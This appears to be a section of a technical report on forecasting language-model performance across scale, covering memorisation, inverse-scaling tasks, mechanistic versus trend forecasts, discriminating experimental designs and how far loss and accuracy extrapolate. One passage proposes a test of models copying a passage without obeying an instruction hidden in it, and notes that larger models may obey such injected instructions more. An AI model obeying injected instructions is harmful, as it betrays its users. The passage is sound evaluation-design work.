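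The developer needs to know which passages the largest model will memorise, but it is easier to predict how many. The published figures imply the total for each model. A straight line through the totals for the models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, plotted against the logarithm of size, gives a forecast for the largest model that is about 90 per cent of the actual total.

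All the models already existed when Biderman and colleagues compared them, so the test was retrospective. The rule also lacks a mechanism, because it doesn't explain why a model memorises one passage and not another. The researchers note that they ignored the content of the text, and they suggest studying it. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) later trained a transformer to predict memorisation from context, and found that memorisation was easier to predict for larger models. Researchers could use the passages that the small models have not memorised to test a hypothesis about which features of a passage lead to memorisation.

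### When the mechanism itself changes

A measurement taken inside a network can sometimes rise before accuracy does. Barak and colleagues (2022) and Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied this in small networks during training. Forecasting a larger model this way would also require showing that the measurement rises from one model size to the next while accuracy stays flat. In grokking, a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* argues that some explanations of grokking start from a network that has memorised all its training data, so they are unlikely to explain jumps in models that see most examples only once.

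A correct account of a small model can also give the wrong forecast if the larger model works differently. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with swapped labels, so that positive reviews are labelled "negative", and then asks the model to label a new review. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models follow the swapped labels, while smaller ones keep to the labels they learned in training.

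In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in newer models, testing OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus at 8 and 70 billion. On one set of film reviews with swapped labels, the smaller models always scored below 50 per cent, while the larger ones often followed the prompt. Someone who had worked out how the smaller models label reviews could have wrongly predicted that the larger ones would ignore the prompt too. A forecaster also can't assume that larger models give more weight to the prompt, because on Memo Trap they often recited the familiar saying despite an instruction not to.

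Wen and colleagues also found that a single model can switch back and forth during training. In one of their tests, which closely resembles the developer's benchmark, the worked examples are sums whose correct answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, and the correct answer to the next sum is 8. A model that continues the pattern answers 4. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The corrected loss law implies that loss changed by less than 0.001 over that period, so a forecast based on loss would have missed both switches.

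The switches do not seem to be ordinary noise. Scores on standard datasets changed smoothly over the same training run, and the switches also appeared in the probabilities of the answers. A single further training step made almost no difference. Merging five consecutive checkpoints into one model reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues think that circuits for copying and for solving the task compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which prevails. When they continued training on text selected to favour one behaviour or the other, the model settled into the favoured behaviour. This preliminary experiment supports the claim about recent text more than the claim about limited capacity.

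A forecast for one checkpoint may therefore fail even if the forecaster is right about both mechanisms. As with training runs that split into successes and failures, it would be better to predict how often each outcome will occur and grade that prediction on many checkpoints chosen in advance. The forecaster should also limit the prediction to one kind of task, because success with swapped labels on one set of film reviews had a correlation across checkpoints of only 0.43 with success on another set, and below 0.1 with success on classifying topics.

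Wen and colleagues tested several internal measures of how complex a model's solution is, and for each one picked the layer where it best matched performance. The average correlations were 0.45 to 0.54, but random numbers treated the same way reached 0.4. A forecaster using such a measure therefore has to name the layer before seeing the results.

### What makes a hypothesis usable

A mechanistic hypothesis is ready to test when it specifies a quantity measurable in the small models, the scale at which behaviour should change, and an outcome that would refute it. Without these, a forecaster can usually fit the explanation to whatever the larger model does. The developer's copying hypothesis is not yet ready to test because it doesn't specify the scale at which the model will stop copying.

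The developer can make the mechanism usable for forecasting by measuring how far the log-probability of the copied answer exceeds that of the instructed one on the 50 conflicting questions. Suppose the average gap is 8 at 10^20 FLOP, 5.5 at 10^21 and 3 at 10^22. If it keeps falling by 2.5 with each tenfold increase in compute, it will be 0.5 at 10^23 FLOP and zero at about 1.6 × 10^23, where the model should follow the instruction on half the conflicting questions. If the gap varies between questions roughly as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2, the 10^23 FLOP model will follow the instruction on about 17 of the 50. Adding the 50 questions where copying works gives a predicted score of 67, while extrapolating the raw scores gives 55.

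Before the run, the developer should write down which results would count against the forecast. For example, an average gap still above 2 at 10^23 FLOP would count against it, because the model would then follow the instruction on only two or three conflicting questions. If one checkpoint could mislead, the developer should also specify which checkpoints count. A forecaster who is unsure of the scale can give probabilities for several sizes, as long as those probabilities make some results unlikely.

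Even a score of exactly 67 would not prove that copying was the cause, because anyone who thought to measure the gap could have predicted that score by extending the same line. Wortsman and colleagues had better evidence for their mechanism because they forced the logits up in a small network and saw the loss worsen. The developer could run a similar test on the small models by disabling the components that continue patterns. The gap should shrink if copying causes the errors. If it stays the same, the developer has no good reason to credit the explanation, even if the forecast turns out to be right.

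## Designing tasks on which trend and mechanism disagree

The developer now has two forecasts for the copying benchmark. The straight line through the small models' scores gives 55 per cent, and the shrinking gap in log-probability gives 67 per cent. With 100 questions, the standard error of a score around 60 per cent is nearly 5 points. A judge who credits whichever forecast is closer to the measured score will therefore pick the wrong one by chance about one time in ten. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and this mistake would be very unlikely.

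A task can distinguish two forecasts only if they predict results that differ by more than the measurement noise. Separating forecasts that are 5 points apart by four standard errors takes about 1,600 questions. If they are 60 points apart, a dozen questions are enough. Adding questions doesn't reduce variation between checkpoints or training runs, but a wide gap between the forecasts can outweigh it. A designer therefore usually gains more by looking for a task on which the forecasts differ widely than by adding questions to one on which they nearly agree.

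### Experiments that discriminate between theories

In statistics, Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, distinguish research that tries to discover the mechanism behind a phenomenon from research that only needs to estimate a process's output. When several mechanisms are plausible, their method calculates after each experiment which conditions would best separate them, and the researcher runs the next experiment under those conditions.

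Hunter and Reiner proposed the earliest criterion of this kind, according to Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues (2022) in *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization*. The researcher fits both theories to the existing data, then runs the experiment on which the fitted theories differ most. This criterion implicitly assumes that every measurement is equally noisy, an assumption that Box and Hill's method avoids. The noise in an accuracy score depends on the accuracy itself. With 400 questions, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points at 50 per cent accuracy but 1 point at 4 per cent, so a 5-point gap is much easier to detect near zero.

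In 1975 Atkinson and Fedorov dealt with another difficulty, which is that someone can often rescue a theory by adjusting its constants. Their criterion treats one theory as true, adjusts the rival to match it as closely as possible, and looks for the experiments on which a gap remains:

T = min over θ of Σ w_i [f1(x_i) − f2(x_i, θ)]²

Here f1 is the theory taken as true, f2 is the rival, θ stands for the rival's adjustable constants, x_i is an experiment, and w_i is its share of the measurements. The researcher chooses the experiments and their shares to maximise T.

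In a scale test, the administrator has usually already set the model sizes, so choosing an experiment mostly means choosing a task. The mechanistic hypothesis serves as f1 and the trend curve as f2, and both must produce numerical predictions. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* describes a similar requirement for experiments on people, where researchers must express their theories as computational models before they can optimise a design.

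Intuition may be a poor way to choose tasks on which the trend and mechanism forecasts disagree. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a study in which Balietti and colleagues asked experts in economics and behavioural science to set two features of an economic game so that competing models' predictions would differ as much as possible. The experts' design cost more and was less informative than a computer-optimised one. A designer of language tasks can at least calculate both forecasts for every candidate task before choosing one.

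### Building a task around an easy strategy

The designer first names an easy strategy that small models might use in place of the intended skill, such as continuing a pattern or ignoring the word "not". The designer then writes questions on which that strategy gives the wrong answer, and measures the strategy and the skill separately in the small models. Before anyone runs the larger model, the designer writes down what the trend and the mechanism each predict for it.

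Some of the questions may already exist. A designer could search ordinary benchmarks for questions in which a negation reverses the answer, like the one about heat flow that Wu and Lo found in MMLU.

Consider a task with two options, one correct and one that the easy strategy favours. Let t be the chance that a model can do the true task, and d the chance that it follows the distractor when it cannot. A model that does neither guesses, and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore

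accuracy = t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2

To measure d, the designer can give the models the easy task by itself. If a model gets 90 per cent of two-option questions right, d is 0.8 after allowing for guessing. To measure t, the designer can replace the tempting wrong option with one that the easy strategy does not favour. A score of 52.5 per cent then gives a t of 0.05.

| Training compute (FLOP) | d | t | Accuracy (%) |
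|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 10^21 | 0.4 | 0 | 30 |
| 10^22 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 14.5 |
| 10^23, forecast from the mechanism | 0.95 | 0.6 | 61 |
| 10^23, forecast from a straight line | – | – | 0 |

The straight line falls to −4 per cent, so the forecast is set to zero. Other trend baselines do little better. A logistic curve fitted to the log-odds gives about 7 per cent, a quadratic curve through the three scores gives 3.5, and assuming no change gives 14.5. All are at least 46 points below the mechanism's forecast, so the administrator's choice of baseline hardly matters here.

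The example also shows why Atkinson and Fedorov adjust the rival theory. If the larger model scored 61, a straight line refitted to all four scores would still typically miss them by 18 points. A refitted quadratic would miss by about 6, and by less than 3 on the largest model. A flexible curve can thus fit most of the reversal once the result is known, although the same kind of curve predicted 3.5 per cent beforehand.

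The mechanism's forecast depends almost entirely on t. At 10^23 FLOP, each extra 0.1 in t adds nearly 10 points of accuracy. If t reached only 0.1, the larger model would score about 12 per cent, close to what the trend baselines predict, and the task would barely distinguish between the two forecasts. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) notes that the best design is sensitive to the constants assumed for one of the theories, and that Atkinson and Fedorov had already proposed designs that average over possible values or prepare for the worst one. The designer should likewise calculate the gap between the forecasts for every plausible value of t, and prefer tasks where it stays wide.

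Small-model values of 0, 0 and 0.05 give a forecaster little basis for predicting 0.6. The forecaster would need a finer measurement, such as the log-probability gap in the copying example or the amount of finetuning needed to bring out the skill.

### Control tasks

A control task is one where both forecasts agree. The simplest control here uses questions where the easy strategy also gives the right answer. A model that follows the distractor is now correct, so accuracy becomes t + (1 − t)(1 + d)/2. The three small models score 50, 70 and 90.5 per cent. For the next model, the straight-line forecast is 100 per cent after capping, and the mechanism-based forecast is 99.

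If the larger model scores 70 on the control questions, both forecasts are wrong, probably for a reason neither considered. The model may not have learned the answer format, or its training may have gone wrong. The administrator should then be slow to credit either forecast for the main task. Without the control, the administrator might mistake a score of 40 on the main task for a partial recovery when the model was answering almost at random.

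Controls also help to expose a forecaster who always bets against the trend. If performance declines and then recovers on every task in the set, someone who predicts a recovery every time will beat the trend baseline without understanding any of the tasks. The set should therefore include tasks on which the trend-based and mechanism-based forecasts both continue the trend, upwards on some and downwards on others.

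The two versions of the task give a second way to measure t. Under the formulas above, the accuracies on the two versions add up to 1 + t. For the 10^22 FLOP model, the accuracies are 0.145 and 0.905, which add up to 1.05, so t is 0.05. This estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.023 if each version has 400 questions. A designer would want about 2,000 questions per version to be confident that t is above zero.

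### When the two abilities interact

The calculation assumes that a model's ability to do each task alone carries over to questions where the two compete. Wei and colleagues considered measuring the distractor task alone but called this "an imperfect ablation", because the two tasks may also jointly affect performance. For example, a model that correctly rounds numbers to significant figures when given that task alone might still fail whenever one of the options is rounded to decimal places.

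The paired questions can show when a small model has some of the skill but rarely uses it when an easy strategy is available. For example, t might be 0.3 when the designer removes the tempting option but 0.05 when calculated from the two versions together. A forecast based on 0.3 would then be too optimistic.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, came close to carrying out the whole procedure with NeQA, the prize task made of negated questions. They built a version with 1,718 two-option questions and split the task into two abilities, answering the original question and telling a negated question from the original. Without the second ability, a model gives the same answer to both, so it does worse on NeQA as it gets better at the original questions. They combine the two with

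NeQA accuracy = q × s + (1 − q)(1 − s)

where q is accuracy on the original questions and s is the score for telling the two kinds of question apart, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero. The table applies the formula to their published scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 Text Series, using a plain prompt.

| Model | Original questions (%) | Telling negated from original (%) | NeQA score implied by the formula (%) | Actual NeQA score (%) |
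|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage | 47 | 49 | 53 | 53 |
| curie | 51 | 50 | 49 | 48 |
| davinci | 88 | 51 | 14 | 31 |
| davinci-v2 | 94 | 95 | 85 | 56 |
| davinci-v3 | 95 | 99 | 93 | 71 |

The formula correctly predicts a fall and a recovery but exaggerates both. Its prediction for davinci-v2 is 29 points too high, far more than the standard error of about 5 points on the 100 questions. To score 56 per cent under the formula, davinci-v2 would have to take negation into account on 57 per cent of the questions, although it could tell the two kinds apart about 90 per cent of the time after allowing for guessing. This looks like the sort of interaction Wei and colleagues had in mind.

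The formula used the larger models' own scores on the separate abilities, so this was not a forecast. It was also not purely a test of scale, since davinci-v2 and davinci-v3 are later versions with different training. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis is meant to explain the direction of a trend, not to predict exact performance. An administrator could test such a formula by asking for one forecast before revealing the larger model's scores on the two separate abilities and another afterwards. If only the second succeeds, the forecaster understood how the abilities combine but not how fast they grow.

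Zhang and colleagues found better evidence for the mechanism by varying its proposed cause. They finetuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on film-review sentences, each followed by a statement of what it did or did not suggest about the film. When 0.01 per cent of the examples contained a negation, larger models did worse on negated statements. At 0.1 per cent, performance fell and then rose with size, and at 1 per cent it rose throughout. Performance on statements without a negation improved with size in every case. A designer could rehearse a scale test on models like these with little compute, because the share of negated examples roughly controls the model size at which the trend reverses.

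The prompt also affects how well a task discriminates between trend and mechanism. When Zhang and colleagues put solved examples before each question, davinci's NeQA score fell from 31 to 9 per cent, while davinci-v2's rose from 56 to 79. This made the decline across model sizes steeper and the recovery larger. When the examples also included written reasoning, davinci already scored 89 per cent, and there was no decline left to extrapolate. The designer can try several prompts on the small models and choose one under which the distractor is strong.

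### Trends that rise towards a fall

The same procedure also works when the trend is rising and the mechanism predicts a ceiling or a decline. For example, a task might require models to copy a passage without obeying an instruction hidden inside it. If c is the chance that a model can copy the passage and o is the chance that it obeys the instruction, accuracy is c(1 − o). The designer can measure c on passages without instructions and o on passages short enough for every model to copy.

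If the small models have (c, o) values of (0.4, 0), (0.7, 0.02) and (0.9, 0.1), they score 40, 69 and 81 per cent. A logistic curve fitted to the log-odds predicts 92 per cent for the next model, and a straight line reaches 100. If finer measurements suggest that the next model's values will be (0.98, 0.5), the mechanism predicts 49 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the inverted U on Prompt Injection, though only after seeing the result. This design may be the more valuable one for safety, because a developer who trusted the rising trend would expect a problem to disappear just before it got worse.

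Ceilings usually separate the forecasts by less. On the developer's copying benchmark, a model that only copies cannot score above 50, while the line predicts 55. The designer can widen that gap by changing the mix of questions. If copying gave the right answer on 90 questions out of 100, the small models would score 72, 81 and 90. The line would then predict 99, which is 9 points above the ceiling of 90. But this mix would make it harder to detect a model starting to follow the instruction, since only the ten questions where copying fails would show the change.

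### Two mechanisms behind one curve

Beating the trend does not establish which mechanism is right, because two explanations can predict the same curve. Suppose the larger model in the distractor example scores 45 per cent, well above what the small models' decline would predict. It may have learned the true task on about 44 per cent of the questions and still follow the distractor on most of the rest, or it may have mostly stopped following the distractor and started guessing, with t still at 0.05. The control questions can distinguish these explanations, because the model should score about 99 per cent on them in the first case and about 60 per cent in the second.

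A designer can separate some rival explanations without a larger model. The decline on Modus Tollens had two possible causes, imitation of a human error and a mere preference for "no". A designer could add equally valid arguments that people nearly always judge correctly, such as "If John has a pet, he has a dog. John has a pet. Therefore, John has a dog." Models that imitate people should keep answering "yes" to these as they grow, while models that merely prefer "no" should get them wrong too.

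Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) used a similar approach in *Controversial stimuli* to compare neural networks as models of human vision. The networks mostly agreed on ordinary images of handwritten digits, so the researchers generated images that two networks confidently classified as different digits, such as a 7 and a 3, and asked people what they saw. At least one network had to be wrong about each image, and both could be. For many pairs of networks, people saw no recognisable digit, which counted against both networks. In the distractor example, a larger model that scored 30 per cent would likewise count against both the line and the mechanism.

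### The case against hand-picked tasks

An obvious objection to designing tasks this way is that choosing them because trends fail on them handicaps the trend baseline. Suppose a trend line and another forecaster each miss by either 5 or 20 points on each of 100 tasks, with equal probability and independently of each other. Both have an average error of about 12.5 points. If someone keeps only the tasks on which the trend line missed by 20, its average error rises to 20, while the other forecaster's stays at about 12.5. The other forecaster then seems to have cut the error by more than a third, even though the two are equally skilled.

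Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured a related effect in language benchmarks. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the test questions that were easy for it. On MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80 to 90 per cent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 per cent. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model did much worse if it came from the same pretrained model as the filter. The study compared models, not forecasts, but a trend baseline is similarly disadvantaged when a designer has used its failures to choose the tasks.

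Phang and colleagues also found that filtering favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. A designer who searches for questions that models get increasingly wrong is likely to collect some whose listed answers are wrong or disputed. People should therefore check the answers without knowing the models' results, as contractors did for the prize tasks. The designer also needs new scores from small models after choosing the questions, because the selection alone could otherwise produce an apparent recovery, as it may have done with Hakim's 115 questions.

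The objection is weaker against tasks chosen because the forecasts disagree. Golan and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They did not need to know the right answer to choose an image on which two networks disagreed, but choosing an adversarial example, an image that fools a network, requires some assumption about the right answer. A designer who picks a task because the trend forecast is 0 and the mechanism forecast is 61 has favoured neither, provided nobody knows how larger models do on the task, but many people do know this for the published prize tasks.

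Even so, the administrator cannot tell from such tasks how often trends fail on ordinary ones. To find out, they can draw a further set of tasks by a rule fixed in advance, such as random sampling from a named collection. The rule should also state which tasks to discard, for example those with fewer than 500 questions. Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 NeQA questions at random, but only from the 944 whose original versions showed clear improvement with scale. They said they did this to make the trends easier to see, but the results may not hold for the 774 questions they left out of the draw.

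The administrator should then report results on the designed tasks and the sampled tasks separately, because a single average can hide differences between them. Golan and colleagues showed people 720 generated digit images and 100 ordinary ones. A network that models how each digit's images are distributed predicted people's judgements best overall, but on the ordinary images alone it did worse than networks trained only to classify. In a scale test, suppose the forecasts disagree on 5 per cent of the sampled tasks. A forecaster whose error is 40 points smaller than the baseline's on those tasks, but 2 points larger on the rest, is ahead by only 0.1 points on average. That forecaster may well understand the mechanism, but a developer who wants the smallest average error would do about as well with the baseline curve.

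Another safeguard is to have people who trust trends and people who trust mechanisms submit equal numbers of tasks, without having run any larger model on them. Both sides then forecast every task. Each side will presumably choose tasks that suit it, so the most informative results are those on the other side's tasks. If the mechanistic forecaster does well only on their own side's tasks, they may simply have known where their one mechanism applies. If they also match the trend curve's accuracy on the tasks its supporters chose, task selection is a much less likely explanation for their success.

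## How large a gap in scale to withhold

The difference between the trend and mechanism forecasts depends on the task and on the size of the withheld model. The mechanism forecast for the developer's copying benchmark was based on the assumption that the copied answer's lead over the instructed one, measured in log-probability, falls by 2.5 with each tenfold increase in compute. The table extends both forecasts to other scale gaps. It includes falls of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 per tenfold increase because three small models are not enough to estimate the rate exactly.

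| Scale gap | Straight line (%) | Lead falls by 1.5 (%) | Lead falls by 2.5 (%) | Lead falls by 3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52 | 51 | 53 | 57 |
| 10 | 55 | 55 | 67 | 83 |
| 30 | 57 | 63 | 86 | 98 |
| 100 | 60 | 75 | 98 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 95 | 100 | 100 |

At a gap of 3, all four forecasts lie within 6 points of each other and "no change" gives 50, so a 100-question test could not distinguish them. At a gap of 1,000, the three mechanistic forecasts are 30 points or more above the line but within 5 points of each other, so the result could show that the model eventually follows the instruction but would give little evidence of when it began to. Gaps between 10 and 100 are the most informative about timing, because the three rates give scores 25 to 35 points apart in that range.

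Published results show that forecasting across a small gap can be easy. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that a language model with eight times the largest compute in the fit landed on the extrapolated curves for both loss and benchmark performance. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) fitted a law to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters as they learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. The law closely predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. But that model is only 2.25 times the size of the largest one in the fit, and efficiency was already levelling off, so a forecast that it would learn exactly as efficiently as the 32-billion-parameter model might also have come close.

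Trends can reverse even across a small gap: some declining trends from the Inverse Scaling Prize turned upwards in a model with only about 4.5 times the compute of the contest's largest. A forecast of "no change" can also hold across a wide gap. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models that handle images, whose language components have 1 to 72 billion parameters. In 30.7 per cent of the pairings of a question with a model series, average accuracy was below 20 per cent. For these pairings, the probability of the right answer rose by only 0.014 between the cheapest and most expensive quarters of the configurations. A forecaster could not have used the 20 per cent threshold to pick them out beforehand, because the averages include the largest models.

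### What the standard formula says about distance

For a straight line fitted to n models, the standard error of a forecast for one more model is

s·√(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here s is the typical scatter of scores around the line, x* is the logarithm of the withheld model's compute, and x̄ is the average of that logarithm across the models shown. Sxx is the sum of the shown models' squared distances from x̄. The 1 under the root allows for the withheld model's own scatter, and 1/n allows for uncertainty about the line's height. The last term allows for uncertainty about the line's slope, and is the only one that grows as x* moves away from x̄.

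For four models spaced one decade (a factor of ten) apart in compute, the square root is 1.58 at one decade beyond the last model, 1.92 at two and 2.30 at three. If s is 2 points, about what it was in the four-option example, the 95 per cent intervals are ±13.6, ±16.6 and ±19.8 points. They are wide even at one decade because fitting a line to four scores leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter, so the interval must extend 4.3 standard errors each way, compared with about 2 for a large sample.

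Showing the forecaster more models narrows the interval more than shortening the gap does. With five models spread evenly over the same range and the same s, the interval at one decade shrinks from ±13.6 to ±9.7. With seven models, it is ±7.3 at one decade and only ±10.3 at three decades.

A larger gap also magnifies errors in individual scores. Lourie and colleagues show that errors at the ends of the fitted range matter most, while an error in the middle only shifts the whole line slightly. In the four-model case, a 1-point error in the largest model's score moves the forecast by 1 point at a gap of one decade and by 1.6 points at three decades. If poor tuning makes the smallest model score 1 point too low, the forecast at three decades is 1.1 points too high.

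All these figures assume that accuracy follows a straight line, which is usually in doubt. On the four-option benchmark, the straight line predicts 44.5, 49.5 and 54.5 per cent at one, two and three decades, while the logistic curve fitted to log-odds predicts 58.5, 76.6 and 89.3 per cent. The difference between them grows from 14 points to 35, but the line's interval widens by only about 6 points on each side. Uncertainty about the form of the curve therefore soon exceeds the uncertainty that the formula measures. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) states the same condition for forecasts of loss. Its uncertainty band widens with the logarithm of the distance, but describes the error only if the assumed power law and floor are right.

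### Loss across a hundredfold gap

The usual curves for loss are accurate enough to extrapolate across large gaps in scale. The open-model project Marin made Delphi, a series of public language models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card for one of them, says that the team registered a forecast of the largest run's final loss in advance. *About Delphi*, a copy of the description from the hosting company FriendliAI, reports that the forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the result and took 300 times less compute than the run. OpenAI also registered some of its GPT-4 predictions, but outsiders can examine the Delphi models and not GPT-4.

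The particle physics forecasts in *Predict before you train* extended to 113 times the largest compute used in the fit, with an average error of 0.26 per cent and a maximum of 0.66 per cent.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 language models to develop a more flexible loss law, which they call Farseer:

L(N, D) = exp(a3·N^γ + b3) + exp(a2·N^β + b2) · D^(−exp(a1·N^α + b1))

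N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and the other nine letters are fitted constants. In Hoffmann and colleagues' law, more training text helps models of every size at the same rate, whereas Farseer lets that rate depend on model size. The main fit used 21 model sizes, from 201 million to 6.37 billion parameters, each trained on at least 11 different amounts of text. This fit predicted the loss of a 25.1-billion-parameter model with an error of 0.47 per cent. Over six test points outside the fitted grid, the average error was 0.50 per cent, compared with 2.68 per cent for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

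The paper describes the 25.1-billion-parameter model as more than an order of magnitude beyond the largest fitted scale, but the model has only about four times the parameters of the largest fitted model. The fitted runs used at most about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so for the description to hold for compute, the larger model must have trained on more than about 230 billion tokens.

Li and colleagues also varied the gap in scale. They forecast the loss of 6.4-billion-parameter models using fits with different maximum model sizes. The error was 0.60 per cent when the largest fitted model had 1.9 billion parameters and 0.06 per cent when it had 5.4 billion.

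Much of this accuracy comes from the choice of formula. *Skaling* (2026) fitted a law with fewer constants to the Farseer runs that used less compute and predicted 112 runs that used more, with an average error of 0.60 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula had an average error 3.9 times as large. Near the best ratio of tokens to parameters, a separate power law for each ratio did slightly better than either formula. An administrator who fixes the number of tokens per parameter, as recommended earlier, therefore makes long extrapolations easier for the baseline.

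### How many models, and how close

Results from specially trained series may overstate the method's accuracy. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected training records from 485 existing models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to them. They conclude that the smallest error to expect is usually about 4 per cent. Differences between random seeds alone can change the loss by up to 3.5 per cent.

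That standard may be good enough for choosing between training methods, but is too loose for this test at small gaps. For the developer's 10^22 FLOP model, the corrected loss law implies that a forecast of "no change" would overestimate the larger model's loss by 2.8 per cent at a gap of 3, 5.4 per cent at 10 and 9.3 per cent at 100. A forecaster with a 4 per cent error would do worse than "no change" at a gap of 3 and narrowly beat it at 10. A forecaster with Farseer's error of about 0.5 per cent would beat it easily at all three gaps.

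Choshen and colleagues found that using models closer in size to the target generally improved forecasts, but not strongly or consistently. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to bring the error below 10 per cent. In Pythia, forecasts for a model 34 times larger were still reliable. Adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse, because one unusual run, such as Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, could distort the whole curve. Withholding each fitted model in turn did not reveal which run was causing the problem. Choshen and colleagues recommend using at least five models, preferably of different sizes rather than repeated runs of one size.

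The gap in scale mattered much more when they had only one model size to forecast from. They took the effect of model size from other families and forecast the loss of the 175-billion-parameter OPT model. The error was 15 per cent when they forecast from the 30-billion-parameter model, 25 per cent from the 13-billion one and 37 per cent from the 8.7-billion one. Across all families, a forecast of no change had an average error of 18 per cent.

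Using checkpoints from throughout each training run also greatly improved the forecasts. For some model families, discarding checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of training cut the error from over 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent.

### Accuracy across the same gap

Accuracy was much harder to forecast than loss for the Delphi models. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the smaller models to predict the 10^23 FLOP model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The actual score was 25.9 per cent. A logistic curve fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOP gave a forecast 13 points too low, and one fitted to models of up to 10^22 FLOP was still 12 points too low. Cutting the gap in compute from 1,000-fold to 10-fold reduced the error by only one point because every model below 10^22 FLOP scored 2 per cent or less. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) had already reported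 poor extrapolation from models whose error was still near its starting level.

A hinted scaling law, in which a stronger model influenced each token of the answer, predicted the target model's result to within 3 points when fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOP. When the fitted models used at most 0.03 per cent of the target's compute, the error over nine choices of fitted models averaged 3.3 points and was 6.6 at its largest. These forecasts averaged several training runs for most model sizes. With one run per size, the average error rose to 10.2 points, so noise in the small models added more error than widening the gap by another one or two orders of magnitude in compute.

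Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how forecast error changes with the ratio between the target's compute and that of the largest checkpoint used in the fit. They forecast how the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would perform on 128 GSM8K problems at the end of its training. They fitted a power law in compute to every checkpoint below a compute cap, forecast the target's result, then raised the cap and repeated the forecast. To predict how often the model would solve a problem in one attempt or in 100, they needed checkpoints within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the factor was about 30. When all the checkpoints used less compute than this, the error grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

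Even within a factor of 100, the forecasts were fairly loose. The error levelled off at about 10 per cent of the negative logarithm of the success rate, so the forecast for a model that really solves 2 per cent of problems would be about 1.4 or 3.0 per cent. As the cap rises, the fitted set also starts to include earlier checkpoints of the target model, which the developer would not have. Results from one model family and one benchmark cannot establish a general limit of 100, but they do show that accuracy becomes unpredictable at smaller gaps in scale than loss does.

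Forecasts are better where the small models already score well above chance, but researchers have mostly tested such forecasts over shorter gaps. Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest model used in the fit. Their power law's error stayed fairly low at most of the cut-offs they tried between fitted and withheld models. Broken curves were less reliable, though sometimes more accurate.

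### Withholding several sizes at once

Lowering the cap on model scale puts the target further away, but it also leaves fewer models to fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive page on a later stage of Delphi's training, lets the reader lower the cap and watch the forecasts at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP get worse until the fit collapses. The result doesn't show how much of the loss of accuracy comes from the greater distance and how much from having fewer models.

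An administrator could separate the two by keeping the shown models fixed and withholding several larger ones, which might use 3, 10, 30 and 100 times the compute of the largest model shown. No published study appears to have compared forecasters this way, so the design is an inference from the results above. Forecasters should submit predictions for all four withheld models before seeing any result. Otherwise, someone who has seen the score at 3 times the compute only has to predict across a further gap of about 3 to reach the model at 10 times. The administrator then plots each forecaster's advantage, the baseline's error minus the forecaster's, against the scale gap.

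Suppose the copied answer's lead falls by 2.5 per decade. A forecaster who predicts this beats the straight line by 1 point at a gap of 3, 12 points at 10, 29 at 30 and 38 at 100. A forecaster who predicts a fall of 3.5 does worse than the line by 3 points at a gap of 3 and 4 points at 10, but beats it by 16 points at 30 and 35 at 100. The second forecaster was right that the model would change but expected the change too early. Withholding only a model at a gap of 10 would have made this forecaster look worse than someone with no explanation, and withholding only one at 100 would have hidden the mistake in timing.

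The plot may also show a gap beyond which no forecaster beats the baseline. This could be because the behaviour depends on something that can't be seen in the small models, or because the largest run was unusual. Repeating that run would help to tell which, but it is expensive at a gap of 100. A forecaster with the wrong rate will tend to be wrong at every size, so the four results are not independent tests, and the administrator still needs many tasks.

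### Matching the gap to a decision, and paying for it

If the administrator can withhold only one model, its gap should match the decision that depends on the forecast. A developer about to scale up tenfold needs to know whether forecasts work at a gap of 10, and success at a gap of 3 would be weak evidence of that. The steps between frontier models vary in size. OpenAI's whole-numbered GPT generations were historically about a hundredfold apart, whereas *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a forum post, estimates that a leading model in 2031 will use only 11 times the pre-training compute of one in 2028.

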